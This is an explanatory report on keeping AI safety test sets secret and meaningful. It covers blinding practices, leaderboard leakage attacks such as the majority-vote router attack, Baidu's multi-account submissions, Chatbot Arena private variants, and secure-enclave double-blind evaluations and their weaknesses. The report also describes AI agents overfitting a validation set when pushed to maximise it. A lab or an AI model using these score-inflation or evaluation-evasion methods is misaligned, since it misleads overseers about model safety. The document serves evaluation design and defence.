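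The Muon g-2 experiment measures how fast muons wobble by counting the wobbles against the ticks of a clock. According to Fermilab's *Why is the Muon g-2 Experiment Shifting Time?*, Greg Bock and Joe Lykken, two Fermilab scientists outside the collaboration, set that clock in March 2018 and kept the exact setting secret. They shifted it from its nominal 40 million ticks a second by an amount within a range that *Status of the Fermilab Muon g-2 Experiment* (2022) gives as 25 parts per million. The wobble frequency is about 229,100 cycles a second, so the disputed 2.4 parts per million came to roughly half a cycle a second, while a shift of 25 parts per million would change the result by nearly six. Analysts could look for faults, compare methods and estimate errors, but they couldn't tell which side their result favoured.

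The team also protected the clock physically. *Alignment of the straw tracking detectors for the Fermilab Muon g-2 experiment* (2020) describes a covered, locked crate that Fermilab scientists independent of the experiment checked every week.

Several groups analysed the same data, and each added its own hidden shift in software. According to *Measurement of the anomalous precession frequency of the muon* (2021), a group chose a phrase, and a program used a hash of it to draw a shift of up to about 24 parts per million in either direction. This stopped the groups from drifting towards one another's answers. The same phrase always produced the same shift, so a determined analyst could presumably have recovered it. The software shift was there to guard against unconscious bias, and the locked clock gave much better protection against cheating.

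When the groups had finished their checks, they switched to a common software shift and compared results. The clock setting stayed secret until the collaboration had decided to publish, which required a unanimous decision. Magnetics Magazine's *Game Changer* recounts that on 25 February 2021, most of the team's 200-odd members joined a teleconference, where two leading members opened an envelope containing the frequency. The result agreed with Brookhaven's, as did later data. *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) gives a final precision of 127 parts per billion, about four times better than Brookhaven's. Because the analysts couldn't see where their answers lay, steering towards the older value is an unlikely explanation for the 2021 agreement.

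Other experiments divide the secret differently. The calculation needs two frequencies, one for the muons and one for the magnetic field. *Muon g-2*, a review of the theory and experiments, reports that nobody at Brookhaven could work on both. *Precision measurements of muonium and muonic helium hyperfine structure at J-PARC* (2025) describes how a team in Japan has a program choose a random offset and encrypt it with a password. After the measurements, someone outside the collaboration keeps the encrypted file until the analysis is complete. If the team keeps the password, neither the team nor the outsider can read the offset alone.

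### What carries over to a test set

The hypothetical lab with 200 hidden prompts could copy several of these practices almost unchanged. Whoever writes the prompts should have no part in building the model, for the same reason that the author of an allocation list shouldn't recruit patients. The lab could record a hash of the finished model before anyone decrypts the prompts, just as trial staff write the patient's name on the envelope before opening it. It could also commit to publishing the result before seeing it, as the muon team did, which would make a bad score much harder to withhold.

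Blinding the assessors may be the most neglected of these practices. Whether an answer is deceptive is often a judgement call, so the people grading the answers shouldn't know whether the old model or the new one wrote them. An answer's style may reveal which model wrote it, but the lab can check this by asking graders to guess. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues include a trial in which cardiologists reviewed heart-scan readings that came either from an AI system or from a human technician. They guessed the source correctly 32% of the time and wrongly 24% of the time, and otherwise said they didn't know, so the blinding was fairly good.

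A custodian could adopt code breaks too. If the model does something alarming during a test, the custodian may have to show the lab that conversation at once. A rule agreed beforehand could limit who sees it and require a record of the disclosure.

A secret offset like the muon team's hidden clock is much less useful for test scores. Suppose a custodian added the same secret number to every failure rate it sent back. The developers wouldn't know whether their seventh version had failed on 6% of the prompts or 16%, but they would know that it beat the other nineteen, which is all they need to pick the luckiest version. The offset worked for the muon team because they wanted the correct value, and no value counted as a better score. The custodian could hide the ranking by using a different large random offset for each version, but then the scores would be useless to the developers.

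The biggest difference is that a trial's outcomes don't exist yet when the team seals its allocation list, whereas the lab's 200 prompts exist in full from the first day. Someone who steals the list can steer patients who haven't yet enrolled, but can't look up how any patient will fare or change the assignments of those already enrolled. Someone who copies the prompts can practise on the entire test in private, as many times as they like, before the official run.

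## Hidden leaderboards: how scores leak a test that nobody has read

A developer who never sees a test can still learn about it, because every score carries a little information about the hidden items. Organisers of machine-learning competitions have dealt with this problem for about twenty years. They want entrants to track their progress but also want the final ranking to reflect real quality.

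### Two scores from one hidden set

Kaggle usually gives entrants the test items and withholds the answers. Each submission answers every item, and Kaggle's server scores the public and private parts of the set separately. The public score appears on a leaderboard straight away. The private score stays hidden until the competition ends, and then it decides the winner. Entrants aren't told which items belong to which part.

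The Netflix Prize, which ran from 2006 to 2009, had the same design. Entrants predicted how customers would rate films. Half of the hidden ratings produced the public scores, and the other half decided who won the $1 million.

The public part serves as validation data and the private part as a sealed test set. The seal is imperfect because entrants have the private items and could adapt to them even without the answers. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* assumes that this rarely had much effect.

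Kaggle also limits how often a team can submit, and before the deadline it usually makes each team choose one or two submissions to count in the final ranking. Without the second rule, a team with 500 submissions would be ranked by whichever one happened to score best on the private part of the test set, which is the best-of-twenty problem on a larger scale.

### Baidu's 200 submissions

Submission limits work only if people keep to them. In 2015 the ImageNet challenge, an annual contest in recognising photographs, allowed two submissions a week to its test server. ImageNet (2015) reported that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015. One account keeping to the limit could have submitted about 48 times.

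Microsoft reached an error rate of 4.94% on 6 February, and Google reached 4.8% on 11 February. Baidu's team then claimed a record, reporting 4.58% on 11 May (AIwire, 2015). The organisers noticed the irregular submissions three days later. They told the team that its results were not directly comparable with anyone else's, and asked it not to submit to the server or enter the challenge for 12 months.

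The team apologised for what it called a mistake. Its leader, Ren Wu, also offered a defence, quoted in dswalter's *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal*. Wu read the limit as two submissions a week per person, and the team's paper had five authors. On that reading, the team could have made about 240 submissions over the period, so its total would have been allowed. But it made more than 40 submissions in five days in March, when five people could have made at most 20, even if those days spanned two weeks.

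The organisers said the extra submissions could have helped the team pick the luckiest of many similar systems, or use the test scores to decide what to work on next. The first effect was probably small. The test had 100,000 images, so the best of 200 equally good systems would gain about 0.18 points if their errors were independent, and perhaps half that if they were versions of one system. Baidu's lead over Google was 0.22 points. The size of the second effect, adaptive reuse, can't be estimated from the submission count alone.

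### How much a score can give away

Suppose a hidden test has n items and a developer tests k methods on it. If the developer fixed all k methods in advance, every score will probably be within about √(log k / n) of the method's true accuracy. For 1,000 items and 100 methods:

√(4.6 / 1,000) ≈ 0.068, or 6.8 percentage points.

If each method can depend on the scores of earlier ones, the error can grow to about √(k/n):

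√(100 / 1,000) ≈ 0.32, or 32 points.

Both formulas leave out constants, so they are a better guide to how the error grows than to its size. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that makes the error grow at the rate the second formula gives. On 1,000 questions with two possible answers each, the attack works as follows.

1. The attacker submits 100 answer sheets filled in at random. Each gets about half the questions right, give or take 1.6 points.
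2. The attacker keeps the sheets that scored above 50%. By luck, these are right on about 51.3% of the questions.
3. For each question, the attacker gives the answer that most of the kept sheets gave.

The vote adds up many tiny advantages, so the combined sheet scores about 57%, or about 60% if the attacker reverses the answers on the bad sheets instead of throwing them away. On fresh questions it would score 50%, because the attacker knows nothing about the subject. The table shows what happens with more submissions when the attacker reverses bad sheets.

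| Random sheets submitted | Score of the luckiest sheet | Score of the combined vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% |
| 10,000 | 56% | 99% |

Choosing the best of many fixed attempts gains very little after the first hundred, but combining them can eventually recover almost the whole answer key. Reporting scores to fewer decimal places helps only if the rounding is about as coarse as the sampling noise. Kaggle rounded to five decimal places, which was far too fine to help.

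The attack also works when the developer, unlike a Kaggle entrant, has never seen the test questions. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows this with "prompt routers", which send each prompt to one of two models by an arbitrary rule, such as whether a hash of the prompt is odd or even. The developer submits many routers, sees which ones score well, and builds a final router that follows the majority of the good ones.

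The hypothetical lab could do this to a custodian's 200 prompts. Suppose it has two models that each deceive people on 20 of the prompts, with no overlap. The choice of model then matters on 40 prompts, and a router that chooses between the models at random will fail on about 20 of them. After the custodian scores twenty such routers, the lab could combine their choices by majority vote, reversing the choices of routers that scored badly. The vote would fail on only about 11 prompts, so the lab could report a failure rate of about 6%, compared with about 7% for the best single router. On new prompts, the vote and every router would fail about 10% of the time. Nobody at the lab would have read a prompt, and the custodian would have followed its secrecy rules.

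No sensible developer would build such a router to improve a product. But a developer who keeps the changes that raised the score and drops those that lowered it is doing something similar more slowly, though the changes may also have real merit.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt propose releasing less information about scores. A leaderboard only has to show the best result so far, so it doesn't have to give an accurate score for every submission. Their method, the Ladder, uses error rates and a fixed step, such as one percentage point.

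1. The organiser records the best published error rate so far.
2. When a new submission arrives, the organiser computes its error rate on the hidden data.
3. If the new rate beats the record by more than the step, the organiser publishes it, rounded to the nearest step, and it becomes the record.
4. Otherwise the organiser returns the old record, and the entrant learns only that the submission wasn't clearly better.

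With a step of one point, the record can fall at most about 100 times, however many submissions arrive. All the other replies repeat a number the entrant already has. This limits how many sequences of replies are possible, and therefore how many methods the replies could have led the entrant to. The proof counts those possibilities and treats them as if the entrant had fixed them all in advance.

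With a well-chosen step, the Ladder guarantees that the published record stays within about (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the true error rate of the best submission so far, whatever strategy the entrant uses. For n = 1,000 items and k = 100 submissions, this is about 23 points, again ignoring constants, which isn't much better than the 32 points from √(k/n). The benefit appears as submissions accumulate. At 10,000 submissions, the Ladder's bound has risen only to 25 points, while √(k/n) has passed 100%.

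In practice, the Ladder does much better than its guarantee. Blum and Hardt simulated the voting attack on 4,000 hidden labels, using a version of the Ladder that sets its step size from the sampling noise. The ordinary leaderboard's error grew rapidly with the number of submissions, while the Ladder's stayed small. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on judging photo quality. The Ladder produced almost the same rankings as Kaggle, with a few neighbouring places changed in the top ten, so honest entrants would have lost little.

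The simplest version runs a separate Ladder for each entrant and assumes that nobody has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant holds. By that calculation, an organiser would need 30 times as many test items to give the same guarantee against an entrant with 30 accounts, like the Baidu team. Blum and Hardt's alternative runs one Ladder for each place on the leaderboard, so it doesn't depend on who is submitting.

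The Ladder has another drawback for safety tests. If a new version of a model scores worse than the last one, the Ladder still returns the best earlier score. That is harmless in a contest, but a lab needs to know when an update has made its model more deceptive. A custodian could use the Ladder during development, but it should publish the actual score of whatever version the lab releases.

### The reusable holdout

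Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) take a different approach in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. Developers work with open data, while an algorithm called Thresholdout controls access to the hidden data. This lets developers check a very large number of results, as long as few of them turn out to be wrong. In the lab's case, the open data could be practice prompts drawn from the same source as the hidden ones.

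1. The lab submits a version of its model. Thresholdout computes the failure rate on the practice prompts and on the hidden prompts.
2. It compares the difference with a threshold, such as one point. It adds random noise to the comparison, so that the lab can't work out exactly where the line fell.
3. If the difference is below the threshold, the lab gets back the practice figure, which it could have computed itself. It learns only that the hidden data roughly agree.
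4. If the difference is above the threshold, the lab gets the hidden figure with more noise added, and Thresholdout deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, Thresholdout stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a method for releasing statistics about a group while revealing very little about any one member. Here the members are test items. If no reply depends much on any single item, the developer can't tailor a model to particular items.

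Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer given before the budget runs out is within a chosen tolerance of the truth. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the test, as long as the number of times the practice figure is wrong grows more slowly than the square of that size.

The guarantee is impressive in theory, but it can't certify a score on a test as small as 200 prompts. Suppose a lab wants 100 answers, each accurate to within 5 points, with 95% confidence and room for ten failures. With the theorem's constants, the hidden set would need about 55 million items. The real requirement is surely much lower, because Dwork and colleagues chose simple constants over tight ones.

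### Ordinary reuse does less harm than theory allows

These bounds describe the worst case. For many years, the best evidence about the typical case came from two studies published in 2019.

A meta-analysis of 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions, compared every submission's public score with its private score. The two rose together. If entrants had been adapting to the public items, public scores would have kept rising while private scores stood still. Even among the top 10% of submissions, the gap between the two scores was typically under one percentage point of accuracy.

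The few exceptions resembled safety tests in having few independent items. In one contest, the public part had only 90 items. In another, about 4,000 items came from seven people, so the effective size was tiny. A set of 200 prompts built from a few scenarios is more like these contests than the typical one. Kaggle entrants also have a good reason not to pursue chance gains on the public part, because they know the private score will decide the winner. A lab that publishes its only score has less reason to be careful.

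In the other study, Recht and colleagues tried to rebuild two image tests, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by following the original procedures for collecting photographs. They then ran existing classifiers on the new sets. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14% on ImageNet. But the classifiers stayed in roughly the same order, and gains on the old tests mostly carried over to the new ones. The usual explanation is that the new photographs were somewhat different and that years of reusing the old tests had done little damage. This is reassuring about rankings, but for a safety claim the failure rate usually matters more than the order. A model that fails on 20% of new prompts after failing on 6% of the old ones is a problem whatever the cause.

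Fregonara and colleagues have since tested deliberate misuse by training 36,000 models on five image and language tasks. For each of 40 combinations of model design and task, they tried random settings in batches of 30 and compared the one that did best on validation data with the one that did best on the test. Choosing on the test raised scores by about 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, and by 0.2 to 2.8 points on the language tasks, which had far fewer items. When every model got this advantage, only two neighbouring pairs changed places, but when only one model got it at a time, 18 of the 40 overtook a rival they would otherwise have trailed.

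A leaderboard on which everyone peeks equally can still show which model is best. This doesn't much help an outsider comparing a lab that peeked with one that didn't. The settings in the study by Fregonara and colleagues were also random, so no choice depended on an earlier score. They acknowledge that a search that learns from its results could do more damage.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, studied searches that do learn from their results. They had AI agents develop models for eight tasks, using scores on the same validation set for up to several hundred rounds. On all eight tasks, scores on data the agents never saw kept pace with the validation scores. When, instead of scores, the agents received only a single bit, "improved" or "not improved", as in a very terse Ladder, they did just as well or slightly better.

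One-bit replies also allow a stronger guarantee. If the organiser stops after seven improvements and the developer makes 100 submissions to a test of 1,000 items, Bertran and colleagues' formula, with its constants included, puts every record score within about 11.5 percentage points of its true value with 95% confidence. That margin is still too wide to support a claim of a fall from 10% to 6%.

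The agents did overfit when the researchers let them read the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data. To detect this, Bertran and colleagues gave a fresh agent the training data and a description of the winning method no longer than 128 tokens (roughly 100 words), and asked it to reproduce the result. The new agent fell short of it at all 38 overfitted checkpoints and at only 6 of the other 64. An auditor could try the same check on a lab's method if retraining is affordable. The experiment doesn't show whether an agent pushed just as hard would overfit if it could see only scores.

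Ordinary reuse may do so little harm for several reasons. Mania and colleagues found that competing models make similar errors. Bertran and colleagues think that successful methods are simple enough to describe in a few words, which leaves little room for details about particular test items. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers mostly react to clear improvements on the previous best, and so unintentionally imitate the Ladder.

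### One test with many scores

The last of these explanations is weaker when a test has several scores. A safety report might grade deception, violent content, privacy and bias separately, and readers will weigh them differently. A version that sets no overall record may still be the best so far for someone who cares mainly about privacy. Many more submissions will therefore be a new best for at least some readers.

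Allouah and Duchi found that with a fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. But if the number of criteria also grows with that logarithm, the test set must grow with the square root of the number of submissions, as in the general adaptive case. This holds even if the organiser reveals only which submission is best.

Allouah and Duchi then tried their router attack on records from four well-known language-model benchmarks with five to ten categories. Under one rule, the attacker saw a router's category scores unless an earlier submission was at least as good in every category and better in one. Under the other, the attacker saw an overall score only when it beat the previous best. They counted "false winners", final routers that came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones.

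| Benchmark | False winners with category scores | False winners with overall records only |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 93% | 56% |
| LiveBench | 88% | 76% |
| HELM Lite | 99% | 1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 100% | 61% |

The attacks used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on the others, far more than any lab would send to a custodian. Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often normal development runs into the problem. Still, a custodian who reports twelve hazard grades for each version reveals more about the test than one who reports a single number, and should probably allow fewer runs.

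### Twenty-seven private variants

The best-known dispute over unreported runs concerns Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a rating for each model, similar to a chess rating. Users write new prompts every day, so there is no fixed set to steal.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025) reported that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the result they liked. The researchers identified 27 private versions from Meta in March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 43 counting the site's separate leaderboard for vision. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also enters models on the site.

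To measure the benefit, they entered two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies got ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model got 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. They also ran a simulation, but the paper describes its result inconsistently. One passage reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, and another reports about 50 points from twenty.

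LMArena, which operates the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said the simulation's result depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions varied, and put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It added that the ratings of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, and that any company could submit as many versions as the site had capacity for.

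LMArena is right that the two copies' ratings were statistically indistinguishable, but choosing the best result exploits exactly this kind of noise. Each rating had a margin of roughly 21 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, a company that entered 27 identical copies and published the best would gain about 20 points on average, which is much less than 100 but more than the gap that contained four models.

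LMArena's better argument is that voting continues after a company publishes its chosen version. New users rate it on new prompts, and the part of its rating that came from luck fades. A fixed set of 200 prompts has no such correction. But new votes can't remove an advantage that comes from learning what the site's users like. Singh and colleagues found that adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed test based on Arena prompts. LMArena replied that an AI judge scores that test, so the gain may not carry over to human voters.

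Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every result permanently and to cap the number of private versions, for example at three at a time. LMArena instead planned to say that companies may test several versions. If a company had tested more than ten in parallel, LMArena would mark the model's rating as provisional until it had received 2,000 fresh votes. The fresh votes would correct for a lucky rating, but readers still wouldn't see the other versions' ratings. Neither proposal ensures that the rated model is the one people get. Willison pointed out that the Llama 4 version that did so well on the leaderboard was not the one Meta released.

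### What a run count adds to secrecy

Evidence that nobody read the lab's 200 prompts doesn't show whether the lab received scores or reported every run. A run count addresses both questions and lets readers estimate how far the result could be wrong. If the custodian ran the test once, after the lab had finished its model, the lab had no scores to learn from, unless it had its own copy of the prompts.

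The count has to cover every version of the test and everyone who acted for the lab, including contractors and subsidiaries. It should also record what the lab received each time. Twenty pass-or-fail replies can form about a million sequences, and a reader can use Bertran and colleagues' formula to convert that number into a margin of error. The margin is 3 points for a test of 10,000 prompts, but 21 points for one of 200, which is too wide to be useful. Twenty full reports with a grade for each hazard could form far more sequences, so the margin would be wider.

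## The case for running the test where neither side can see it

To test a closed model, the custodian of a hidden test usually has to send the prompts to the model's developer. Otherwise, the developer would have to hand over the model's weights, which are expensive to produce and could be dangerous to lose. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights in readable form just to keep a benchmark secret.

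Researchers have often been careless when sending test items to developers. Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024), in *TRUCE*, cite a review in which 42% of the papers may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, because the researchers used the models under terms that didn't rule out training on their conversations. The leaks totaled about 4.7 million test items from 263 benchmarks. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside testing works well only if both sides can keep their secrets, and that current methods protect the evaluator's secrets especially poorly.

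A secure enclave might let the two sides run the test without showing each other the prompts or the model. The evaluator sends in the prompts, the developer sends in the model, and only the result comes out. If this works, the evaluator no longer has to rely on the developer's promise not to keep the prompts.

### How an enclave works

Suppose the nonprofit with the 200 prompts rents a computer from a cloud company. The company controls the machine, so it could copy the prompts from its memory. It could also run different software from what it promised and return a false result. An enclave guards against both in six steps.

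1. *Keys in the chip.* The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. *Encrypted memory.* When the enclave starts, the chip creates a fresh key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever goes to disk. If the cloud company copies the memory or removes the disk, it gets only scrambled data. The chip destroys the memory key when the enclave stops.
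3. *Measurement.* Each layer of software hashes the next one before passing control to it, from the firmware through the operating system to the program that runs the test.
4. *Attestation.* The chip signs a report that lists these hashes. The report includes a nonce that the nonprofit supplied, which shows that the report is new, and a public key that the enclave has just created.
5. *Reproducible builds.* A hash alone shows only that the enclave is running some particular software. If the source code is public and compiling it always produces exactly the same file, anyone can rebuild the software and find out which program the hash belongs to.
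6. *Release after the check.* The nonprofit checks the signature, the nonce and every hash. If they all match, it sends the prompts over a channel that only this enclave can decrypt.

Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is trustworthy. If the operating system accepts remote logins, an administrator could log in after the check and change the code. A badly chosen program could also send the prompts to someone. Enclave systems therefore disable remote login, keyboard and screen, and restrict outgoing messages, but somebody still has to read the code.

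The lowest layers, such as the processor's built-in microcode, are closed source, so nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild them. Trask and colleagues consider this acceptable because users already have to trust the manufacturer's signature. These layers are also the same for every customer, so a cloud company can't use them to single out a particular customer.

### When both sides have secrets

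An enclave of this kind protects one customer from a cloud company, but a safety test involves two customers who also don't trust each other. If both can read all the code, the problem is fairly easy to solve. In a classic puzzle, two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing how much they have. They could start an enclave with a short public program that takes one number from each, announces who is richer and deletes everything. Both would read the program and check the attestation before sending their numbers.

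But the lab's code for running its model and the nonprofit's code for scoring the answers may be secret too. If so, each side would have to let code it can't read run alongside its own secrets. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code if software in the enclave confirms that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list. The list would include adding two arrays of numbers, for example, but not opening a network connection. The nonprofit would then know that the lab's hidden code couldn't send the prompts anywhere, even without knowing what it was computing.

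### The 2026 pilot

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced what it called the world's first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) uses "double-blind" differently from clinical trials, to mean that the evaluator can't see the model's weights and the developer can't see the prompts.

The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from an older generation. AVERI, the institute that Brundage founded, tested it first, on prompts from AILuminate's reserve set that no model had ever processed. They covered hazards such as biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI's staff encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers and graded them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own private set, designed to draw out content that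 would be harmful in Singapore. PySyft, software made by the nonprofit OpenMined, coordinated the two sides. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses in either test.

AVERI's test ran on a machine in Google's cloud with one NVIDIA H100, a graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory. Intel's enclave technology, TDX, encrypted the machine's main memory, and the GPU ran in its own confidential mode.

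The procedure has seven steps.

1. The developer gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator gathers the prompts and the code for the test. They confirm that they want to go ahead.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. This party can also switch the enclave off, but has no other special powers.
3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software and checks it.
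4. If the two sets of code have to fit together closely, each party can upload a fake model or fake prompts for the other to practise with.
5. Each party uploads its real material, with parts of the code blacked out if it wishes.
6. Each party reads the other's visible code, gets confirmation that the hidden parts call only approved functions, and gives its approval.
7. When both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever party they agreed on, or to both.

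The technical paper does not report safety scores, the number of prompts or the running time, and it gives AILuminate's version as 1.0 in one place and 1.4 in another. The pilot is therefore evidence that two organisations can run such a test, but not that Gemini is safe.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) that used no real secrets. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential tests. The trial ran on an H100 and an AMD processor in Microsoft's cloud.

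With everyone on one call, it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to write, approve and run the test. The computers took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that to move the files, run the model and return the results. People spent the rest agreeing on what to run. Participants asked for something simpler, like the padlock icon that shows web users their connection is secure.

The 2026 pilot's main advance was that the organisations trusted the method with material they really wanted to protect. The pilot didn't solve the coordination problem, and Trask and colleagues still regard legal agreements and code review, not computing power, as the main bottleneck.

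### How far to trust the pilot's secrecy

Google's announcement says flatly that the company cannot see the evaluator's prompts. According to the technical paper, cheating is still possible with an enclave, but the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer would have to collude.

This assumption is reassuring if the nonprofit rents its machine from a company with no stake in the test, since that company would have little reason to collude with Intel to see 200 prompts. But in the pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner, so the evaluators had to trust the company that wasn't supposed to see the prompts not to collude with Intel.

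Trask and colleagues also disclose three ways in which the pilot fell short of their design. The most serious concerns the code that runs Gemini. Rewriting it to use only functions from open-source libraries would have been too much work, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of it or rely on the approved list to restrict the parts it couldn't see. AVERI knew and accepted this. There is no sign that the hidden code copied any prompts, but step 6, which is meant to rule that out, couldn't do so completely.

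The operating system inside the enclave was easier to inspect, since its source code is open and Google publishes the expected hashes. But outsiders can't rebuild an identical file, because each build requires private signing keys. An evaluator could confirm that the enclave's hash matched the published one, but had to trust that the build process, which outsiders had validated, had produced that hash from the public code.

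Finally, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. In the full design, each participant independently checks the manufacturer's signature.

Because of these gaps, Google might have been able to get the prompts without help from a chip maker. It would have had to do this deliberately, for example by hiding a leak in its code or vouching for altered software, and an employee could have exposed it. An ordinary test over the internet doesn't prevent even accidental copying. So the pilot probably protected well against carelessness and casual curiosity, but much less well against a company determined to cheat.

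Everyone who wrote the paper belongs to a participating organisation, and half of the 30 authors list Google as an affiliation. The first author lists both Google and OpenMined, which names Google among its early funders. The authors deserve credit for disclosing the weaknesses, but it would be useful for a security team with no stake in the method to try to break it.

Researchers have also published attacks that defeat enclave hardware's protections, so a valid attestation is only as trustworthy as the chip and firmware that produce it.

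The evaluator could fix some of the pilot's gaps by choosing a cloud company that doesn't own the model, verifying the attestation itself, and requiring software that anyone can rebuild. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) suggests running a test separately on several manufacturers' hardware, so that readers can decide which attestation to believe. This makes the result harder to fake but the prompts easier to steal, because a thief needs to break only one of the systems.

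Even a perfect enclave protects the prompts only while the test is running, and it doesn't protect copies stored elsewhere. It also doesn't stop the lab from picking whichever of twenty versions scored best by luck. Its main benefit is that the nonprofit can reuse the prompts on the lab's next model.

### Tying the result to the model people use

A lab could still send one model into the enclave and give its customers another. The pilot's paper describes hashes of the software in the enclave, but not a published hash of Gemini's weights that outsiders could use for comparison.

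Schnabl and colleagues designed their system with this problem in mind. It has three stages.

1. *Preparation.* If the model is too large for the enclave that will run the test, the developer can compress it inside another enclave. The chip signs a statement that the small file came from the large one.
2. *Audit.* The auditor uploads the test and the scoring code, and the developer uploads the model, all encrypted. The enclave runs the test and produces a single overall result. It then publishes a signed record in a public log, with the result alongside hashes of the model, the code and the test.
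3. *Use.* A customer's prompt goes to an enclave that will load a model only if its hash matches the record. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the prompt, the model and the test result.

For the hypothetical lab, this would be good evidence that the system tested is the system described, at least for customers who use the model through such an enclave. It would also help show that the test was fixed in advance. Rajore and colleagues point out that the owner of a hidden test could show auditors good questions and then run poor ones. If the owner has published a commitment to the test, the enclave can open the commitment and check that it matches the questions about to be used.

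A drawback of the preparation stage is that the result describes the compressed model. Schnabl and colleagues tried their system on a compressed version of Llama 3.1, an open model with eight billion parameters. The compressed version answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for a less compressed version on an ordinary GPU. The share of toxic responses was similar, at 2.4% and 2.6%. Compression might therefore leave a safety score nearly unchanged, but a lab would need to show this for its own model and test.

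### What the protection costs

Trask and colleagues say their enclave adds less than 5% computing overhead, but they took this figure from NVIDIA and did not measure it in the pilot. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the overhead on a newer GPU, the B200, by running the same models on the same machine with and without the protection. The protection made the models about 1 to 3% slower with well-configured software and 30 to 40% slower with standard software.

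The difference comes mostly from how the processor sends instructions to the GPU. In confidential mode, each instruction travels over an encrypted channel and takes about 12 microseconds longer. In a simplified simulation of a language model, the processor sent about 181 instructions per step. Sending them one at a time made each step 2.4 times slower, while bundling them into one cut the slowdown to 4%.

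Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing company, Confidential.ai, so they have an interest in reporting a low number, though their method seems careful. They assumed the security works and didn't measure how long it takes to start an enclave or check its attestation. They also tested only within a single machine of eight GPUs. Trask and colleagues expect the largest models to need encrypted clusters of many machines, and according to the report on the 2024 trial, the timing of messages between GPUs in a cluster could reveal secrets about the model.

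People who don't want to trust a chip maker can use secure multi-party computation instead. The lab's computer holds the weights, the nonprofit's computer holds the prompts, and the two exchange scrambled messages until they have computed the answers together. Neither side learns the other's data unless someone breaks the underlying cryptography. The nonprofit must know the model's architecture, however, and the most efficient versions assume that both sides follow the protocol.

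Rajore and colleagues built a platform, TRUCE, that supports multi-party computation and four other methods. A test can run in an enclave, or the model's owner, the test's owner or an outsider can be trusted with everything. The team timed several of these methods on an H100. For the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, each test item took 0.0530 seconds without protection, 0.0535 seconds in an enclave and 12.27 seconds with multi-party computation.

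| Method | Model | Cost relative to an unprotected GPU |
|---|---|---|
| GPU enclave (Asad and Grunseid) | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | about 1.015 times the time |
| GPU enclave (Rajore and colleagues) | Llama 2, 7 billion | about 1.01 times the time |
| Enclave without a GPU (Schnabl and colleagues) | Llama 3.1, 8 billion, compressed | about 48 times the price |
| Multi-party computation (Rajore and colleagues) | Llama 2, 7 billion | about 232 times the time |

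Schnabl and colleagues report an overhead of 21.7 times the cost of a GPU, but that figure is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. Using the enclave roughly doubles the price, to $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on a GPU.

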